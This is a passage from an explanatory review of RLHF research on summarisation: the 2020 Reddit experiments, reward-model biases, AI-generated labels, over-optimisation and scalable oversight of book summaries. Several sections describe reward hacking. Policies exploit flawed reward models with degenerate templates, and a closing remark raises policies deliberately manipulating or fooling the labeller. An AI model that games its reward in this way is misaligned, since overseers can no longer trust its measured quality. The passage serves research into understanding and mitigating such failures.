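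1. A program collects summaries of the post from several sources, such as the author, the supervised baseline and earlier policies, and a labeller compares two of them. The author's own begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship". Someone who hasn't read the post might think he has just come out of a long relationship, which is the kind of problem that reading the summary first brings out. The supervised model's summary mentions the girl and the beach and asks what to bring, but leaves out that this is his first date.
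2. The reward model, which reads the post with one summary at a time, trains on the labeller's choice.
3. The policy writes its own summary of the post, and PPO adjusts the policy according to the reward model's score minus the KL penalty.

After writing a million summaries of many different posts in training, the larger policy begins its summary of this one with "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach." The summary includes his request for tips on what to do and bring, and mentions that he is nervous and excited. It covers more of his situation than the supervised summary, although it omits the festival and ends with an uninformative "Thanks!"

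### Results on Reddit posts

Labellers preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback policy to the reference summaries 61% of the time. The rate was about 70% for the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback policy and 43% for the largest supervised model. The supervised model has 13 billion parameters in the paper's tables and 12 billion in OpenAI's post.

Part of that lead came from length. Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies learned to write up to the limit of 48 tokens. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a formula to the labellers' choices between summaries from any two sources $A$ and $B$:

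$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ preferred})}{P(B \text{ preferred})} = q_A - q_B + c\,\log\frac{\text{length}_A}{\text{length}_B}$$

Each source has a quality $q$, and $c$ measures the effect of length. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term and predicts the result for equally long summaries. For the larger policy, this lowered the 70% to about 65%. Length accounted for about a third of the policy's advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

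This may not all be bias, since a 45-token summary has room for facts that a 30-token one must leave out, and a reader may be right to prefer it. The correction also assumes that length has the same effect whoever wrote the summary. The policy stays ahead with or without the correction, so these doubts don't change the main result.

Labellers also rated single summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. A summary with any claim that wasn't in the post could get at most 5 for accuracy. The feedback policies beat the supervised baselines on all four measures, with the biggest gain in coverage. The larger policy got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the references.

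Copying, the main weakness in 2019, did not return. The researchers measured the share of a summary's word pairs that also appear in the post in the same order. It was 46% for the larger feedback policy and 49% for its supervised baseline. The smaller policy copied slightly more than its baseline, 53% to 49%.

OpenAI's own labellers, whose choices had trained the reward model, again judged the summaries in these tests. The results are easier to trust than those of 2019, because the labellers agreed with the researchers on 73% of the evaluation questions. However, the reference summaries were a modest standard, since Reddit users write their TL;DRs quickly and without pay. OpenAI acknowledges that a careful human writer would probably have done better than the policy.

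### From Reddit to news

The researchers then tested the policies on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with no further training. The summaries were about half as long as usual for these articles, so labellers rated them individually.

| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Average overall rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7 billion parameters | 127 | 4.41 |
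| Pretrained only, 6.7 billion | 142 | 4.60 |
| Human feedback on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on news, 6.7 billion | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, a Google model fine-tuned on news, 11 billion | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

On news articles, a model trained to imitate Reddit users' summaries was rated slightly lower than one that was only pretrained, while the policy trained with feedback on the same kind of posts was rated much higher. The policy therefore seems to have learned something about summaries in general from the comparisons. Its summaries were rated close to those of a model of the same size trained on news summaries, but well below the article's first three sentences used as a summary.

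OpenAI's post adds that the policy would beat the references if the summaries were the same length. That requires a long extrapolation, estimating the quality of the policy's summaries at 314 characters when they averaged 175 and rarely differed from that by more than 60.

The smaller policy also presented an airline's opinion as fact when summarizing an article about a family taken off a plane because of a crying toddler. The airline defended its decision, and the policy wrote that the incident "was later determined to have been justified". The larger policy correctly attributed the view to the airline.

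### What the reward model had learned

The researchers trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons to see how size and data affect accuracy. Doubling the model's size improved accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. Doubling the data improved it by about 1.1, so going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 gains only a little over three points. They also trained each final reward model three to ten times and kept the best one, because random differences in training affected the result.

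The next table shows how often different judges agreed with a labeller about two summaries from the same source.

| Judge | Smaller supervised model | Larger supervised model | Larger feedback policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 69% | 71% | 60% |
| Larger reward model | 71% | 70% | 62% |
| Smaller reward model | 66% | 68% | 57% |
| Rule: pick the longer summary | 54% | 57% | 56% |
| ROUGE | 58% | 57% | 50% |

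The larger reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller did. Every predictor except the length rule was least accurate on the feedback policy's summaries, probably because two good summaries are harder to tell apart. ROUGE did no better than chance on them.

On news articles, the larger reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). The appendix gives 64.8% for the smaller reward model and 62.4% for always picking the longer summary, so both models were only slightly better than choosing by length. The main text gives 62.4% for the smaller model, which seems to be a mistake.

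In a more demanding test, labellers made small corrections to improve existing summaries, and other labellers compared the two versions without knowing which had been edited. The table gives the appendix's figures, which are one or two points higher overall than those in the main text.

| Type of edit | Smaller reward model chose the edit | Larger reward model chose the edit | People chose the edit |
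|---|---|---|---|
| Made the summary shorter | 64% | 66% | 76% |
| Made the summary longer | 87% | 89% | 89% |
| All edits | 81% | 84% | 86% |

The larger model favored edits that added words as often as people did, but it favored edits that removed words ten points less often. This is the clearest evidence of its bias towards length. The bias is understandable, because length is a fairly good sign of quality in ordinary data. The averages imply that about three quarters of the improvements made the summary longer.

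The reward models were sensitive to small changes in meaning. When someone swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger model scored the original higher 97% of the time. In a summary about a man's crush, changing one word so that he "still" liked the girl instead of not liking her raised the score by 0.64, which corresponds to a predicted 65% chance that a person would prefer the corrected version.

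The reward models also gave high scores to some poor summaries. The larger model scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58% of the time. Another test used posts from r/tifu, a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. Adding "What should I do?" to a reference summary of one of these posts makes it worse, but the smaller model scored the longer version higher in 66% of cases, and the larger model did so in 26%. Most of the training posts asked for relationship advice, so a closing question had usually indicated that the summary matched the post.

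### Better labels or a better method

Some of the difference may come from data quality, because the feedback policies learned from carefully supervised contractors, while the supervised models learned from whatever Reddit users had written. In a fair comparison, contractors would spend the same labelling time writing good summaries, and a supervised model would be trained on them. Stiennon and colleagues agree, but say they could not afford to do this.

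Such a model would have had a decent amount of data. The comparisons took thousands of hours, and even 2,000 hours is nearly two minutes per comparison, while comparing clips of a robot took three to five seconds. If writing a careful summary takes twice as long as comparing two, people could have written over 30,000 summaries in the same time.

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, studied a similar trade-off using OpenAI's comparisons. They divided a fixed number of training examples between demonstrations and comparisons, and trained Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters with direct preference optimisation. With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more, it was better to make most of the examples comparisons. On Reddit summaries, training on 5,000 examples with a quarter demonstrations worked as well as training on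 20,000 with three quarters demonstrations.

This supports using comparisons and weakens the idea that a supervised model only needed more data. But the demonstrations were the same TL;DRs, so it doesn't show what carefully written demonstrations could have achieved. The judge was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Counting examples also assumes that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1 for a human demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison, so the assumption is reasonable for simple tasks.

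### The cost, the labellers and the reviewers

OpenAI defends the cost of the method, including the 320 GPU-days for the larger policy, by pointing out that a small model trained with feedback beats a much larger one trained without it. It concludes that, for a specific task, using feedback is cheaper than using a larger model. This comparison includes computing but not the labellers' wages or the researchers' time.

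Twenty-one labellers answered a voluntary survey. Among them, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino, 62% were women, and two thirds were under 40. The labellers applied the researchers' idea of a good summary, and the 77% agreement rate measures how well they had learned it. Stiennon and colleagues think this approach is acceptable for summaries, but not for questions on which people disagree about what the model should do. For those questions, they would want members of the affected groups to help define good behaviour and to work as labellers.

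*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that preference datasets should include each annotator's answer, so that a reward model can learn the range of opinion. OpenAI collected only one label for most pairs, which makes this impossible. The 4–3 split over the wedding dress would normally appear in the data as a single vote for one side.

The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 as *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. Its reviewers praised the experiments but found little new in the method. One reviewer wanted comparisons with other summarisation systems, particularly Google's PEGASUS. The researchers replied in their appendix that PEGASUS had only 500 million parameters and that its summaries of similar posts had done worse than the human ones. Two reviewers complained that too much of the evidence was in the appendix. After the researchers responded, one of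 them raised the paper's score from 2 to 6.

A third objection was that nobody had tested whether collecting labels in batches works better than collecting them online, and this objection is valid. Between 2019 and 2020, OpenAI changed the labellers' training and pay, the timing of the labels, the size of the models and the policy's starting point. The copying disappeared, but the experiment cannot show which change was responsible.

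### Repeating the experiment

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, repeated the training with Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and reused OpenAI's labels. The released training set has 92,858 comparisons, although the 2020 paper reports 64,832. The researchers trained models of three sizes, with four runs of each, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 compare the models' summaries with the reference summaries.

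Larger models again did better. GPT-3.5 chose the summaries of the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy nearly 80% of the time, and the 2.8-billion-parameter policies beat the 1.3-billion-parameter policy that OpenAI had released. Policies trained with reinforcement learning beat supervised ones at every summary length, so length doesn't explain their advantage here either. The method was less reliable at one billion parameters, where two runs drifted so far from the starting model that GPT-3.5 chose their summaries less than 20% of the time.

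The replication was close but not exact. Huang and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had reused the 116,722 training posts from the supervised stage for reinforcement learning, so they went through those posts more than eight times in their own run. The 2020 appendix, however, describes the larger set of 287,790 posts.

Much of their paper concerns small choices that can ruin a training run. For example, the reward model's score is meaningful only at the special token that ends a summary. A summary that reaches the length limit without this token therefore gets a fixed score of −1, which also teaches the policy to finish within the limit. If a programmer uses the same token to fill empty space in the training data, the usual training code ignores it everywhere, so the model never learns to stop.

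On OpenAI's confidence scale, 1 and 9 both mean certainty, but in favour of opposite summaries. Huang and colleagues took 1 to mean the lowest confidence, so they were also surprised that their largest reward model was about 80% accurate on labels with a confidence of 1. Its accuracy was lowest, at about 58%, in the middle of the scale, where labelers were least certain.

### Labels from a language model

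Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested whether people were needed to provide the labels. At Google, they had a large language model, PaLM 2, choose between the summaries in each of OpenAI's pairs. The model first wrote out its reasoning. They then used the probabilities the model gave to the answers "1" and "2" as the label, for instance 0.6 and 0.4. Because the order of the summaries influenced the answer, they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

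The researchers trained one small policy on these labels and another on OpenAI's human labels. People then ranked the summaries.

| Comparison | Share preferring the first |
|---|---|
| AI labels against supervised baseline | 71% |
| Human labels against supervised baseline | 73% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% |
| AI labels against reference summaries | 79% |
| Human labels against reference summaries | 80% |

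In the last row, Google's evaluators, presumably a different group from OpenAI's labellers, strongly preferred a policy trained on the OpenAI labels. So the 2020 result probably does not just reflect labellers recognising their own taste.

PaLM 2 matched the human label 78% of the time. Lee and colleagues compared this with the 73% to 77% agreement among people in the 2020 experiment, but the comparison favours the AI because they tested it only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident. Two smaller labelling models matched the human label 74% and 63% of the time. But a policy trained on labels from the smallest model, which was the same size as the policy, still beat the supervised baseline 68% of the time.

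They also tried removing the reward model. The labelling model rated each new summary from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward was the average rating weighted by the model's own probabilities:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid x, y)$$

The program then rescaled this to between −1 and 1. With the smallest labelling model, people preferred the resulting policy to the one trained through a reward model 60% of the time. One likely reason is that a reward model trained on old summaries becomes less reliable as the policy changes, while the labelling model isn't trained on such summaries.

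Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Policies trained on the two kinds of label sometimes made different mistakes. The one trained on human labels made up a poster's age, while the one trained on AI labels wrote run-on sentences and ended several summaries with "How do I get over this?" when the post contained no such question. A blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

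*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, accepts that AI labels can match human ones on summaries. It describes AI labels as a stand-in for the probability that a person would prefer one text to another, so any bias or overconfidence in the AI judge can distort what the policy learns. The review points to recent work that uses a little good human data to correct many AI labels. When Lee and colleagues combined the two kinds of label in 2023, they saw no improvement over human labels alone.

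## What happens when a learned reward is optimised too far

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimise a policy against a reward model before the model's scores became useless. They trained a series of policies against a single earlier reward model, which had learned from about 47,000 comparisons, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

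Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. As optimisation continued, people's preference for them fell behind the reward model's predictions and then dropped. Eventually, a higher score meant a summary people liked less. Researchers use the term over-optimisation for this fall in true quality as the reward model's score rises.

One of the heavily optimised policies drifted 250 nats from its starting model, compared with 18 for the main policy of the same size. In a 48-token summary, this means each token was on average about 180 times as likely under the heavily optimised policy as under the starting model, compared with 1.45 times for the main policy.

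The paper's appendix prints eight of this policy's summaries. One, about a broken fridge, begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" All eight contain three question marks in a row, the words "negatively effecting", the same insult and a plea such as "pls halp". Six mention an attempted compromise, although none of the eight reference summaries does. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the summaries still give the rough gist of each post.

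The policy had apparently learned one template that scored well and applied it to everything. The smaller reward model tended to overrate closing requests for advice, and the pleading may be an exaggerated form of these.

### Keeping the best of N

A policy can also exploit a reward model without any training. In best-of-N, the starting model generates N texts for a prompt, and a program keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Each answer takes N times as much computation to produce, but the method is simple and uses only the order of the scores. Researchers can therefore use it to compare measures with different scales, such as a reward model and ROUGE.

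The drift of best-of-N has a formula. Rank every text that the starting model might write by its score, and let $v$ be the share of texts that score lower than a given one. For a single random text, $v$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N texts falls below $v$ only if all N do, which has probability $v^N$, so its probability density is $Nv^{N-1}$. This is also the factor by which best-of-N multiplies the probability of a text at rank $v$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor:

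$$\int_0^1 N v^{N-1} \log\left(N v^{N-1}\right) dv = \log N + (N-1)\int_0^1 N v^{N-1}\log v \, dv = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

In the last step, the remaining integral equals $-1/N$. For N = 64, the drift is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. For N = 2,048, it is 6.6 nats. A drift of 250 nats would take about $e^{251}$ texts, so best-of-N cannot drift nearly as far as the policy that wrote "pls halp".

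The derivation assumes that no two texts get the same score. In practice a model may write the same text twice, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula then gives an upper bound on the drift. For example, a model that always writes the same text doesn't drift for any N.

Stiennon and colleagues tried best-of-N sampling, with N up to 2,048, on summaries from their smaller supervised baseline. At the same average reward, labellers found best-of-N and PPO summaries about equally good, but the PPO policy had drifted further from the baseline. Drift is therefore a poor way to compare how strongly two methods have optimised against a reward model.

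They also used ROUGE to pick the best of N summaries. Quality peaked at a smaller N, and at a much lower level, than with any of the three reward models they tested. ROUGE did worse even though it compares each candidate with the human-written reference summary, which the reward models are not given.

### Selecting for the errors

Suppose a text's score is its true quality plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed around zero. A text with score $s$ then has an expected quality of

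$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score} = s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

If the quality of texts and the reward model's error vary equally, a text that scores 3 has, on average, a quality of 1.5 and an error of 1.5. Choosing texts for their high scores therefore also favours those that the reward model overrates. Texts with higher scores are still better on average, so with this kind of error the chosen texts are worse than their scores suggest, but quality does not fall as scores rise.

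Quality falls if the reward model most overrates some of the worst texts. In a variant of the example above, quality and error still each have a standard deviation of 1, but one text in 1,000 is strange in a way the training comparisons never covered. Its true quality is −2 and the reward model's error is +8, so it scores 6. The table shows what best-of-N then selects.

| N | Chance that a strange text is among the N | Average score of the chosen text | Average true quality |
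|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.5 | −0.4 |

As optimisation continues, the reward model's score keeps rising, while the quality of the text rises, levels off and then collapses. A reward model can be accurate on 999 texts out of 1,000 and still fail this way, because optimisation favours the one it overrates. Reinforcement learning can reach such texts faster than sampling, since each strange text that earns a high reward makes similar ones more likely.

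### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring the curve precisely with human labellers would be very expensive. At OpenAI, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a reward model of six billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, always choosing the answer it scored higher. The researchers used up to 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, the proxies, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised policies against each proxy and used the gold model's score as the true quality.

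Their formulas use the square root of the drift, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. Each formula has two constants fitted to the data, $\alpha$ for the early gain and $\beta$ for the later loss. The formulas determine where the gain peaks and where it has all been lost.

| Method | Gain in true quality | Peak | Gain back to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $d = \alpha/2\beta$ | $d = \alpha/\beta$ |
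| Reinforcement learning | $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ | $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ | $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

Best-of-N thus loses all its gains when drift reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less satisfactory near zero drift, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

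Larger proxy reward models did better. With reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was almost the same for every size and $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew, so a larger proxy mainly delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak. More data also helped, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, but training on 8,000 different ones helped a lot.

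A larger policy was not noticeably better at exploiting the proxy. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started better and gained less, but both peaked at nearly the same drift, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence about much more capable policies, and the researchers warn that their curves may no longer hold once a policy can deliberately manipulate its reward model.

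They also use the formula for independent errors to interpret the results. Independent errors cannot make quality fall, but it did, so something else must be involved. They attribute the fall mainly to the reward model failing on texts unlike its training data, such as the strange texts in the example.

One published example shows how uneven optimisation is for a single prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" It used a small proxy reward model with 12 million parameters.

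| N | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A long sentence about a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A long sentence about a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model correctly scored the pothole above the sponge. It is a convenient stand-in for people, but it sometimes makes mistakes, and the experiment treats its scores as true quality even when they are wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the gap between a labeller's choices and what people really want, which was the problem with the 2017 gripper.

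### Measurements since 2022

Gao's models are from the GPT-3 generation, but later researchers have found the same curve in other systems. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall with PPO on OPT, a family of openly available models, using a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model.

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied direct preference optimisation and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods well. Correcting for length during training did not eliminate over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably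 consistent across methods and model sizes, and adds that it can appear before the first pass through the training data is complete.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the true quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a drift of at most $K$ nats, no policy can gain more than

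$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given response suits a given prompt. The reasoning behind the second term is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the policy has no information about any others. Even the best of $2M$ random draws is only moderately better than the average one. With $p = 1$, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only 37%.

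The theory also suggests that the best amount of drift grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. For the roughly 65,000 comparisons in the 2020 experiment, the second term is at most 11.8 nats. OpenAI's main policies drifted 14 and 18 nats and still did well, but that doesn't contradict the theory, because PPO drifts further than best-of-N for the same improvement.

The theory is drastically simplified because it assumes that a comparison carries no information about responses outside the dataset, whereas a reward model is useful because it generalises. To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each amount of data, they found the N that gave the highest true quality. With the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 57% for $M$ itself. But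 $\log M$ without the square root explained 99.0%, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The results for the larger proxies did favour the square root. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human labels or with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### A stronger KL penalty

One remedy is to penalise the policy for drifting from its starting model. Gao and colleagues tried penalties of several strengths and found that true quality, measured by the gold score, depended only on how far the policy had drifted. A stronger penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, much as ending training sooner would have. At a given drift, the penalty raised the proxy's score but not the gold score. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a penalty can keep a policy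 from going past the point where true quality peaks, but only if somebody knows where that point is, and it cannot make the peak higher.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a penalty can also fail completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Their result concerns rewards with heavy tails, meaning that very high scores become rarer more slowly than any exponential:

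$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(\text{reward} > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

For such a reward, they show that a policy can have an average score as high as you like while drifting as little as you like from the starting model. The policy copies the starting model nearly all the time and very occasionally produces a text with an enormous score.

Suppose the original policy has a $1/x^3$ chance of scoring above $x$. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds at least 1 to the average score, with a KL divergence of about 0.013 nats from the original policy. Raising the chance of a score above one million to one in a million instead adds at least as much, with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. With a light tail, such as a chance of $e^{-x}$, either change would require a divergence of about 1 nat, so aiming for more extreme scores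 would not reduce the divergence.

Such a policy is no more useful than the starting model if the enormous scores come from errors and true quality has a light tail. But Kwa and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy's true quality grows without bound as the penalty weakens, provided that quality has no upper limit and the errors have light tails and are independent of quality.

The negative result shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. A model with a limited text length can write only finitely many texts, so its rewards cannot be strictly heavy-tailed, though they can come close enough for the argument to matter. Kwa and colleagues therefore examined two open reward models. One model's scores were roughly normal on text written by a chatbot but harder to classify on random tokens. The other's scores were roughly normal on random tokens. A search for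 texts with extreme scores found little. Using the best one 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by more than 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03.

Heavy tails therefore don't seem to explain the over-optimisation that researchers have seen. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails, because the texts with the largest errors also tend to be bad, as in the earlier example. They cannot rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search would find more extreme scores. A reward with an upper limit would avoid the heavy-tail problem, but in some tasks it would distort the goal. For instance, the reward for a program that trades shares should reflect the size of even a huge loss.

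### Several reward models

Another remedy is to train several reward models and reward a text only if they all score it highly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this in a set-up like Gao's. Conservative ensembles, such as those that use the lowest score any member gives, showed no over-optimisation with best-of-N. With PPO, they also needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. Taking the average score was less reliable when the labels were noisy.

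Taking the lowest score from an ensemble works as long as its members make different mistakes. It exposes the strange texts in the earlier example if only one of three reward models overrates them, but not if all three do. At Google, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because some errors were common to every member. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, presumably because the members' mistakes overlapped less, but separate pretraining is far more expensive.

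Most later work has tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* gives one shared network three outputs, which performed about as well as three full reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other options, such as averaging the parameters of several reward models into one.

### Fresh labels

The robots and Atari agents of 2017 and 2018 needed new comparisons throughout training, and OpenAI's 2020 experiment collected them in batches. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what this should gain. Divide a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and add up the gains:

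$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k$$

The last term is the benefit of the fresh labels. It grows more slowly with each round. The second round adds $0.69\beta d$ and the fourth adds $0.29\beta d$. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and that each round continues from the previous round's policy.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. In each round, the gold model compared the latest policy's answers to each of 1,000 instructions. After one round, quality collapsed to below the starting model's level when the policy drifted more than about 200 nats from that model. After four rounds, quality stayed above the starting level even at large drifts. Most of the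 improvement came in the first three rounds, and none of the methods the researchers tried eliminated over-optimisation entirely.

Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Averaging the old reward models with the new one was no better than using the newest alone, though combining them helped more when the reward models were larger.

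Restarting the policy from the supervised model in every round also worked best. Policies that continued from the previous round, as Gao's estimate assumes, often could not recover once they had over-optimised. They had lost most of the variety in their answers, so even a better reward model could do little to improve them. In the third and fourth rounds, their average quality never rose above the starting level.

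Fresh labels are the best supported of these remedies. But a program supplied the labels in Wolf's experiment, as in most of the Atari runs, so a policy could gain nothing by fooling the labeller.

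## Book summaries, and work that people cannot easily check

All the experiments described so far needed someone who could tell which of two outputs was better. That takes seconds for a clip of a robot and a few minutes for a Reddit post, but much longer for a summary of a novel. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) reports that labellers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than an hour to summarise it. Someone who hasn't read the book can't check whether a summary is accurate, though they can still judge whether it is clear.

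### Two proposals from 2018

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposed recursive reward modelling, in which trained agents help people judge the next agent. People first train an agent $A_1$ on a task they can judge alone. $A_1$ then helps them judge the work of $A_2$, which helps them judge $A_3$, and so on. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, the helpers could summarise the plot, describe how the characters develop and check the grammar. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and people can judge how well it is done. The plan assumes that judging work is easier than producing it. The helpers must also cover every aspect of quality, because training may make a neglected aspect better or worse. The researchers left open whether a helper's small mistakes would lead to larger ones in the next agent.

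*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a better helper for harder questions. To compare two designs for a transit system, for example, the person might ask about usefulness, cost and risks, and then split each of these questions again. The researchers tested the method on five small computing problems. In one, a fixed shuffle $\sigma$ rearranges 64 items, and the model must say where item $x$ ends up after many shuffles. A question about $2k$ shuffles splits into two about $k$, since $\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))$. The models learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers.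 They needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of answers. But a short program did the splitting, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up real problems.

### Cutting up a book

Wu's team at OpenAI tried a simple version of these ideas on whole books, with a fixed rule for splitting the work:

1. A program cuts the book into sections of about 600 tokens, preferably at natural breaks such as the end of a chapter.
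2. The model summarises each section in at most 128 tokens. It also reads its summaries of earlier sections, as many as fit, so that it knows the story so far.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the same model summarises them in at most 192 tokens.
4. The program joins up to eight of the new summaries at a time, and the model summarises those. This repeats until one summary is left.

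The average book had about 200 sections and 20 summaries at the next level, usually followed by two more levels. The models came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family and could process only 2,048 tokens at once, so the books had to be split for the models as well as for the labellers.

*Romeo and Juliet* is one of OpenAI's published examples. The newsletter Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives the word counts:

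| Level | Pieces of text | Total words |
|---|---|---|
| The play | 72 sections | 25,433 |
| Summaries of the sections | 72 | 5,809 |
| Summaries of those summaries | 7 | 692 |
| Final summary | 1 | 116 |

A section of about 350 words becomes a summary of about 80 words. Roughly ten of these summaries then become one of about 100 words, and the last step combines seven of those into a single summary.

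In the final summary, Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave, which is a serious mistake, since in the play he buys it to kill himself. The mistake probably comes from a line in which Romeo tells the poison to come with him to Juliet's grave, where he must use it. Read alone, the line doesn't make clear who will drink the poison. Wu and colleagues count it as an advantage of the method that a reader can trace such a mistake back down the levels of summaries to the original passage.

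### Labels and training at each level

Labellers either wrote a summary or compared two that the model had written. At the lowest level they read a passage from the book, and at higher levels they read the joined summaries from the level below. They judged a summary only against this text. If one of the seven summaries of *Romeo and Juliet* already had the mistake about the poison, a labeller reading them would have had to treat the mistake as accurate. Wu and colleagues would have liked labellers to check the original book when something looked wrong, but this would have complicated the work, and the models could not read enough text at once.

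The labellers looked for coverage, accuracy and coherence. At higher levels, they also looked for larger themes instead of a string of events. To prevent the preference for long summaries seen in 2020, they chose the summary that was better for its length. Length then had no significant effect on the ratings.

Training otherwise followed the 2020 method of a supervised baseline, a reward model and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Each summary received its own reward, so a poor final summary didn't lower the reward for the section summaries it was based on.

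The researchers trained the model in stages, from the lowest level up, because labelling a summary of bad summaries wastes people's time. They trained it first on the opening 10 to 13 sections of each book, then also on the summary that combines them, and finally on all levels, moving on when the results looked good enough. By the last stage, the model could already summarise whole books.

Between rounds, they restarted the policy from the latest supervised model. When they had earlier continued from the previous policy, the summaries became less varied and tended to begin with a character's name and the word "reflects". Wolf's later experiments on repeated rounds also supported restarting.

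### What readers of the books thought

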